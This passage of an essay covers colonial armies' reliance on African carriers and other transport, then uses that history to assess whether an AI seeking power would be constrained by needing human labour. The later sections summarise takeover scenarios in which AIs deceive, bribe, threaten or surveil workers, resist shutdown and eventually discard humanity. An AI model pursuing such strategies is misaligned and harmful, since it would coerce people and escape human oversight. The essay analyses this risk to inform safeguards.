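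Military Wiki's *Second Madagascar expedition (1894-95)* gives a total of 6,000 deaths, four-fifths of them French, and puts deaths from disease at about a third of the force. A Russian account summarised by AfTeR, a research project on Russian writing about Africa, gives 6,000 deaths among the 15,000 soldiers alone. The lower figure for soldiers, 4,800, is more likely because it is about a third of 15,000, which matches the share killed by disease. Many of the other dead were probably auxiliaries.

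On 4 August Duchesne decided to send a light column ahead to the capital, Tananarive, but he would not let it start until the road reached Andriba, in the interior. The column left on 14 September, with pack mules instead of wagons, and arrived at the end of the month. Weapons and Warfare gives its strength as 1,500 men, while the September cable gives 4,000. In either case, most of the army France had sent did not take part in the final march.

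The column's success only partly supports the critics, because it set out from a depot that the road had helped to stock and still nearly ran out of food. Weapons and Warfare's *The French route to Antananarivo* describes the daily ration falling from sixteen biscuits to eight and then to four, while soldiers sold single biscuits for ten francs. If the capital had held out for a few weeks, the column might have starved. The campaign suggests that the French should have used pack transport from the start, but it is weaker evidence that they could have managed without carriers and drivers.

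### The Sudan, 1896–98

In 1896 an Egyptian army under a British general, Herbert Kitchener, began to invade the Sudan. The Khalifa Abdullahi ruled the country from Omdurman, on the Nile. Boats could carry most of the army's supplies, but cataracts blocked long stretches of the river. Kitchener therefore built a railway of about 230 miles straight across the desert from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed, which bypassed a great bend in the Nile. Churchill, who served as a cavalry officer in the last stage of the campaign, describes the work in detail in *The River War*.

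The builders had learned the job on an earlier line along the river. The army enlisted a Railway Battalion of 800 men for that line, including Egyptians, men from several Sudanese peoples, and prisoners from the Khalifa's army, who still wore their old uniforms. About a hundred Sudanese civilians, mostly former soldiers, worked with them. The Niles says that the authorities released 200 prisoners to work on the railways. The army enlisted another 1,500 men for the desert line, and Edouard Girouard, a young Canadian engineer, directed the work.

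The engineers faced a problem much like that of Wallace's carriers, because a locomotive uses up the water it carries. They mounted a hundred 1,500-gallon tanks on trucks and calculated that a train going to the end of the line would need a third of its carrying capacity for its own water. Carriers who found no food on the road would have eaten about four-fifths of their loads over a similar distance. Two wells then eased the problem, but this was partly luck, since eight deeper borings later found no water.

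The gangs began laying track in earnest on 8 May 1897, when 40 miles were already down, and reached Abu Hamed on 1 November. They averaged just over a mile a day, counting a halt of more than two weeks while a separate column, supplied by camels, captured the town. Falling water then exposed more cataracts further up the Nile, and Kitchener had to find money to extend the line. The railway reached the River Atbara in July 1898, and within a week trains had brought up three months' stores.

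Until then the army used every kind of transport it could get. In December 1897 a box of biscuits travelled 1,141 miles from Cairo to Berber in ten stages, nearly all by rail or boat. Camels carried it for only 24 miles, but delays over those miles could hold up everything else. On an earlier camel route, convoys always lost at least 30 per cent of their loads.

Churchill concluded, "The Khalifa was conquered on the railway." The campaign is a good case for transport as the main problem, but few other places in Africa offered the same advantages. The desert was fairly flat and had so few wells that raiders could hardly reach the line. Wadi Halfa already had workshops and a river link to Egypt. Even in the Sudan, an earlier railway had failed. In 1885 Britain started a line from Suakin, on the Red Sea, to Berber, but gave up after spending almost £1 million and laying 20 of the planned 280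 miles.

### Where nothing else would do

Armies had alternatives to carriers in highlands, deserts and river valleys. They had far fewer in tsetse country away from navigable water, where animals died, roads hardly existed and railways took years to build.

The enemy's movements also mattered. Kitchener could lay track at a mile a day because the Khalifa was waiting for him at Omdurman. In German East Africa, Smuts was chasing an army that kept retreating, and a railway could not have followed it through the bush.

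Whether a substitute for carriers was too expensive also depended on who was paying. Britain spent £8.6 million to free a few dozen hostages and punish their captor, but in 1917 it refused Wallace's request to raise wages for people who had served repeatedly as carriers. Carriers looked cheap partly because the army's accounts left out lost harvests, deaths after discharge and often the wages of men who disappeared.

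Armies that used substitutes for carriers needed fewer people to carry loads, but they still depended on a large manual workforce. The campaign in Abyssinia required 12,000 followers, the one in Madagascar thousands of drivers and porters, and the desert railway a camp of some 2,500 people at the end of the track.

### Would conquest have failed without carriers?

Without carriers, many campaigns would have failed when and how they were fought. Wolseley could not have reached Kumasi in 1874, and Northey could not have advanced from Northern Rhodesia. It is much harder to show that Europeans would never have conquered these regions without them.

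Without carriers, Germany could have held the coastal towns of German East Africa, which its navy could supply, but would have struggled to reach the interior. Judging by when the colony's railways were finished, conquest by rail might have taken twenty years longer, and building the railways inland would also have required local labour. In the Congo, without carriers, steamers could hardly have reached the upper river until the Matadi railway opened in 1898, some sixteen years after carriers first brought them round the rapids.

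A delay that long could have changed the outcome, because African rulers might have bought more modern rifles or European governments might have lost interest. But the evidence for a long delay is much stronger than the evidence for failure.

Conquest also depended on African soldiers and on firearms. Most of the soldiers in the German conquest were African, as were 3,500 of the 3,780 men under Sir James Willcocks in Asante in 1900. Firearms often gave the colonial armies an overwhelming advantage. At Arogye, below Magdala, British infantry used breech-loading Snider rifles in battle for the first time, and Featherstone reports that none of the infantry died. The museum puts the Abyssinian dead at more than 500. This advantage disappeared when the other side had similar weapons. According to Greiner, the warriors who beat a German column at Moshi in 1892 had breech-loaders.

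Steamers moved armies cheaply, and in the Sudan they also carried guns, but they could go only where rivers were navigable. Quinine protected Europeans against malaria if they took enough of it regularly. It had been available for decades by 1895, yet disease still killed about a third of the French force in Madagascar.

Divisions among Africans could matter as much as any of these. Napier, the British commander in Abyssinia, made agreements with Tewodros's enemies, who let his army cross their land. This protected a supply line that a hostile population could have cut at many points. Without these agreements, his mules might not have got the army to Magdala, where its rifles won the battle.

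A victory can depend on several conditions, none of which is enough alone. The German columns that lost near Iringa in 1891 and at Moshi in 1892 both had porters. Carriers enabled those columns to reach the battlefield, but they do not explain why some columns won and others lost. The explanation must lie in what differed between the battles, such as weapons, numbers, surprise and local allies.

Greiner argues that the German state depended on carriers because it had no other way to move goods over long distances. Pesek argues that carriers limited how many of their troops the British and Belgians could bring into battle. Hodges shows how much of the population the work absorbed. Featherstone describes small colonial wars as mainly "campaigns against nature rather than against hostile armies", emphasising sickness and terrain. These views are compatible, and all support the claim that carriers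 limited what armies could do. They do not prove that conquest would have failed without carriers, because that would require judging what governments would have done instead.

### What the defenders gained

African armies faced many of the same transport problems. In the Asante forest, draft animals were of as little use to the defenders as to the British, and the Asante also relied on people to carry powder and food. But a defending army was closer to its own farms and stores, knew the paths, and usually had less equipment. Featherstone points out that the weapons that made European armies superior in battle also tied them to a base and a line of communication.

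Where there was no food along the road, the weight of supplies that had to leave an invader's base grew faster and faster with distance, as in Wallace's calculation. A defender could exploit this by retreating and taking the food away. The Germans did so in East Africa from 1916, when they were under attack. They also depended heavily on carriers, but their retreat forced a much larger enemy to supply itself over ever longer distances.

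The Khalifa tried something similar. He had the district around Berber cleared of camels, boats and grain, and planned to fight near his capital. When Kitchener's army stopped for months after its first advance, the Khalifa thought it was afraid. Churchill shows that the army was using the time to prepare the railway. Waiting would have been a good strategy against an army supplied by carriers, but it gave Kitchener time to build. Clearing the district also turned its inhabitants against the Khalifa.

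Defenders also had trouble keeping an army together. Thousands of fighters in one place would soon eat what the surrounding villages could spare, and many of the fighters had crops to tend. A European army could bring food from overseas and choose when to attack. Shorter supply lines helped African states delay an invasion or make it harder, but seldom allowed them to keep up a long war against an enemy who could return the next year.

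### Why carriers had so little bargaining power

An army that needed 10,000 carriers could still do without any one of them. So to win better terms, carriers had to stop work together when the army could not wait, and be able to survive the consequences. Recruitment and discipline made this difficult.

Officials usually negotiated with chiefs and headmen rather than with the carriers themselves. A chief could gain money or favour by meeting his quota, and risked punishment if he failed. A man might save himself by running away, but this did not raise his neighbours' wages.

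Carriers were also easy to replace. Experienced porters could earn more, but armies could make do with people who had never carried professionally, even if more of them fell ill. Armies could also replace more specialised workers. On the first Sudan railway, foremen from Lower Egypt earned high wages because nobody else knew how to lay track. Most proved unsatisfactory, and Churchill reports that the army gradually replaced them with men from the Railway Battalion who had learned the trade on the job.

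Carriers who refused orders on the march could be shot. Greiner recounts that in 1891 a German officer, Wilhelm von Zitzewitz, shot a porter for disobedience a few days after an allied chief had supplied the man. Mule drivers were also under military discipline. In Abyssinia, officers of the Punjab transport trains could sentence their men to flogging or up to two years in prison.

Porters in the caravan trade once had more power, because a merchant who treated them badly might struggle to hire a crew. Rockel, whom Greiner quotes, concludes that by the mid-1890s porters "were gradually losing the struggle" for control over their work. Conscription weakened them further by mixing professionals with villagers who often did not share a language and wanted only to get home. When the British did keep people from the same chiefdom together, in 1895–96, they paid the chiefs. This gave the chiefs,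 who were best placed to organise a refusal, a reason to prevent one.

On the Gold Coast in January 1874, whole communities of carriers left within days, when they were close to home and the troops were just landing. Few later carriers had all these advantages.

### Where commanders had to give way

Carriers seldom won better terms, but shortages of them often forced commanders to change their plans. One shortage delayed Wolseley's advance in 1874 by nearly two weeks. In Northern Rhodesia in 1917–18, a lack of fit men and fear of revolt helped end the mass levy and then compulsory recruitment.

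The need for carriers also influenced which soldiers an army used. African troops needed fewer loads carried than European troops did, so commanders had a practical reason to rely on them, besides their lower cost and greater resistance to local diseases.

Armies sometimes protected carriers under attack, or let hungry ones eat part of their loads, because otherwise the supplies would not have arrived. On the East African coast in early 1915, the army offered carriers higher wages because it could not quickly replace their skills, but about six months later a conscription law gave it much cheaper labour.

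## What does this history suggest about an AI that needs human physical work?

Some researchers worry that an AI could one day try to take power from people. Software can plan and send messages, but it needs a machine or a person to lay a cable or mend a pump. If an AI seeking power still needed people to build, carry or repair things, would that need protect them?

Colonial armies also depended on the people whose land they were taking. Their history is useful for testing the idea that nobody can rule people against their will while depending on their labour, but not for predicting whether an AI will seek power.

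### Where the conquest comparison comes from

The comparison between colonial conquest and AI takeover goes back at least to Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was responding to the view that an AI would need godlike technology to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo thinks they won through somewhat better technology and more skilful strategy and diplomacy.

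All three found local allies. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local warriors. A few months later, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A commenter added that the Spanish then ruled through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Kokotajlo imagined a war in which one human side had AI advisers. The advisers would end up in charge, and the people who obeyed them would suppress those who did not.

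In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky addressed the problem that AIs lack bodies. He assumed AIs no smarter than skilled people, but estimated that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He argued that these AIs could earn money, operate robots remotely, and win human allies through promises, deception or threats.

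Critics of Kokotajlo's post objected that smallpox accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. He added a caveat, then withdrew it after reading more history, and he points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. The objection does not apply to the African campaigns, because disease there often killed the European invaders. But the invaders' advantage in weapons was usually much larger by then, so they are weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough for conquest.

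African carriers do not seem to have come up in this debate. They add to the example of the conquistadors' allies because many carriers wanted only to go home, while most of those allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

### Human labour in recent scenarios

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone to forecast. AIs would reach it when, even if every human died, they could keep their power stations, chip factories and robots running and make more copies of themselves indefinitely. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this milestone would also destroy themselves. But she finds it plausible that AIs could take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

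Needing people gives a ruler a reason not to kill them all, but it may not stop the ruler from controlling them or working many of them to death. The British army in East Africa could not do without its carriers, yet tens of thousands of them died.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debated how many people such an AI would need. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would not put up with it. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the work is so spread out. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there.

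Cotra guesses that today's AIs also need tens of millions of people. She argues that if the number fell to thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support a takeover.

An AI could also direct human workers as an ordinary business practice. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 analysis by the research group Forethought, treats this as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion. Workers would wear sensors, and AI would advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over the work. The estimate combines rough guesses about the gains from better workers, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs. Kokotajlo expects something similar. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, describes superintelligent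 AIs coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

If coaching worked this well, employers would need fewer experienced workers. Workers would then lose bargaining power, much as professional porters did when armies conscripted villagers.

AI agents can already hire people on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets them pay people to make deliveries, take photographs and attend events, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* treats the site as probably a joke, but reports the founder's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours.

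Paid work was much scarcer. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 post office errand that attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. The company says on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it has since organised recordings of household chores to train robots and helped with an AI-managed laundromat. RentAHuman is evidence that people will take work from an AI, but not that AI agents can yet manage a large workforce.

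### Robots in late 2026

Factories operated about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. A person who brings parts to a specialised robot and repairs it is doing something close to a carrier's work, and Lee points out that the robot can often do most of a job with that help.

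Humanoid robots could in principle replace that person too, but there are far fewer of them. The market research firm IDC (2026) counted just over 18,000 shipped in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026).

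Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. IDC figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply a world total of about 24,000 for the first half of the year. But Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report of over 40,000 from China alone. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid robot.

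Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. IDC found that more than 85 per cent of deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for early 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehousing and logistics for 5 per cent, about 4,000 robots in total. DIGITIMES reports that recent growth has come mainly from shops, theme parks and public places.

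Cotra agrees that humanoid robots are not very useful yet, but suspects that their software is the main problem. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, short battery life and repair costs, which better software might not fix.

Even with rapid growth, replacing tens of millions of people with robots would take years. If shipments were 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, the total would pass ten million in 2033, assuming none wore out. That growth would mean 800,000 shipments in 2030, while IDC forecasts about 510,000.

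### The argument from the carriers

The history supports a simple argument:

1. Conquering armies did not have enough labour of their own to move their supplies.
2. They got it from local people through wages, chiefs and force.
3. Carriers often refused, but usually at different times and places, so they seldom stopped a campaign.
4. Therefore, needing people's labour does not by itself prevent a conqueror from ruling them.

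The conclusion is only that a general rule is false, so a few clear cases are enough to support it. Whether an AI could do the same depends on how well each premise applies to it.

An AI without robots would depend on people for much more than a colonial army did. The armies needed Africans to carry supplies and recruited many as soldiers, but their rifles and ships came from European factories that kept running whatever the carriers did. An AI would also need people to run the factories, mines and power stations.

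Some of these people would also be hard to replace. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could learn much of the rest by trial and error. Until AI had learned it, a chip technician would have more bargaining power than a conscripted villager did.

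### Could an AI compel people?

When wages failed to attract enough carriers, colonial officials could send soldiers, which an AI might not have. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because most recruitment through chiefs also relied on force or the threat of it.

The difference between the conquerors and an AI is smaller than it first appears, because the conquerors recruited most of their soldiers in Africa and so also relied on local people to coerce others. But they started with officers, weapons and a government that could pay the troops. An AI would first need the loyalty of people who already had weapons, or influence over a government that commanded such people. Kokotajlo's scenario of AI advisers assumes something like this, and without it the comparison with impressment is weak.

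Wages could still get a lot of work done without force, as they did on the coast of German East Africa. Companies already pay people to build and maintain the equipment that AI runs on. Most of those people would have no reason to stop if an AI began making more of the decisions, as long as their jobs and pay stayed the same.

### Could workers refuse together?

Carriers generally knew which army they were serving and had some idea of what awaited them, which is why so many fled. People hired through a company might not know that an AI had ordered the work, or its purpose, and they cannot refuse to help with a takeover if they do not know about it. But it would be hard to hide the purpose from tens of millions of people for long, especially from engineers who understood what they were building.

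Modern workers could also organise more easily than carriers did, and a strike could spread in hours, because workers now have phones, unions and news from other countries.

Colonial governments had too few officials to watch every carrier or find everyone who hid. With the sensors that Forethought describes, an AI employer could watch every worker at once and negotiate with each one separately, which would make it harder for workers to slack or organise unnoticed. But if they took off their earpieces and went home, the AI would still need someone to bring them back.

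Workers who refused to work for an AI would also need a way to live without wages. Many carriers who fled could live off their gardens for a time. Most people in cities buy their food and would soon run short of money, though governments and unions could support them, which nobody did for the carriers.

### When robots replace the workers

Railways and lorries eventually replaced carriers on many routes. For the carriers this was mostly a relief, and colonial governments still wanted them as taxpayers, farmers and labourers. An AI with enough capable robots, however, might have no further use for people. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects the default path to end in human extinction because AI could pursue its goals better without people. Zvi Mowshowitz argues similarly in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that society as a whole needs to keep people around to do the work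 for now, but later will not.

People may also help end this dependence. The RentAHuman workers who record household chores are producing training data for robots that might later do those chores.

How long the dependence would last is disputed. Forethought estimates that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of its methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its physical capital. At that rate, factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. Forethought thinks running them day and night under better management would shorten this to a year or less.

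Lee expects the step from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years, and the prototype does not yet exist. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. If Lee is right, people would have decades in which refusing to work for an AI could still be effective, but if Forethought is right, they might have only a few years after the software was ready.

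In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra helps to explain why even heavy automation might leave people with some power. She calls an industry "adequate" once machines could keep it going without people, however slowly. No major industry has reached this point. Modern farm machines multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would stop if nobody could work on farms. So workers who do only 1 per cent of a job can still stop all of it if they all refuse and nobody can replace them.

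As the number of necessary workers falls, they can act together more easily, but they are also easier to bribe or guard. Refusal might therefore be hardest to overcome while an AI still needs many people with scarce skills in several countries.

### What dependence could still do

Even a temporary refusal to work could matter much more against an AI than it did against a colonial army. The carriers' desertions in January 1874 only delayed Wolseley, and the Asante could not disable his army while he waited. People who discovered an attempted AI takeover, however, might be able to shut down the computers involved. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself.

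Institutions could also refuse, as the Colonial Office did when it banned compulsory recruitment in Northern Rhodesia in 1918. Governments, unions and companies that control power or chip production could play a similar role if they could still act independently of the AI.

For this reason it would be useful to know how many people AI production needs, and which ones. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and to track how the number changes.
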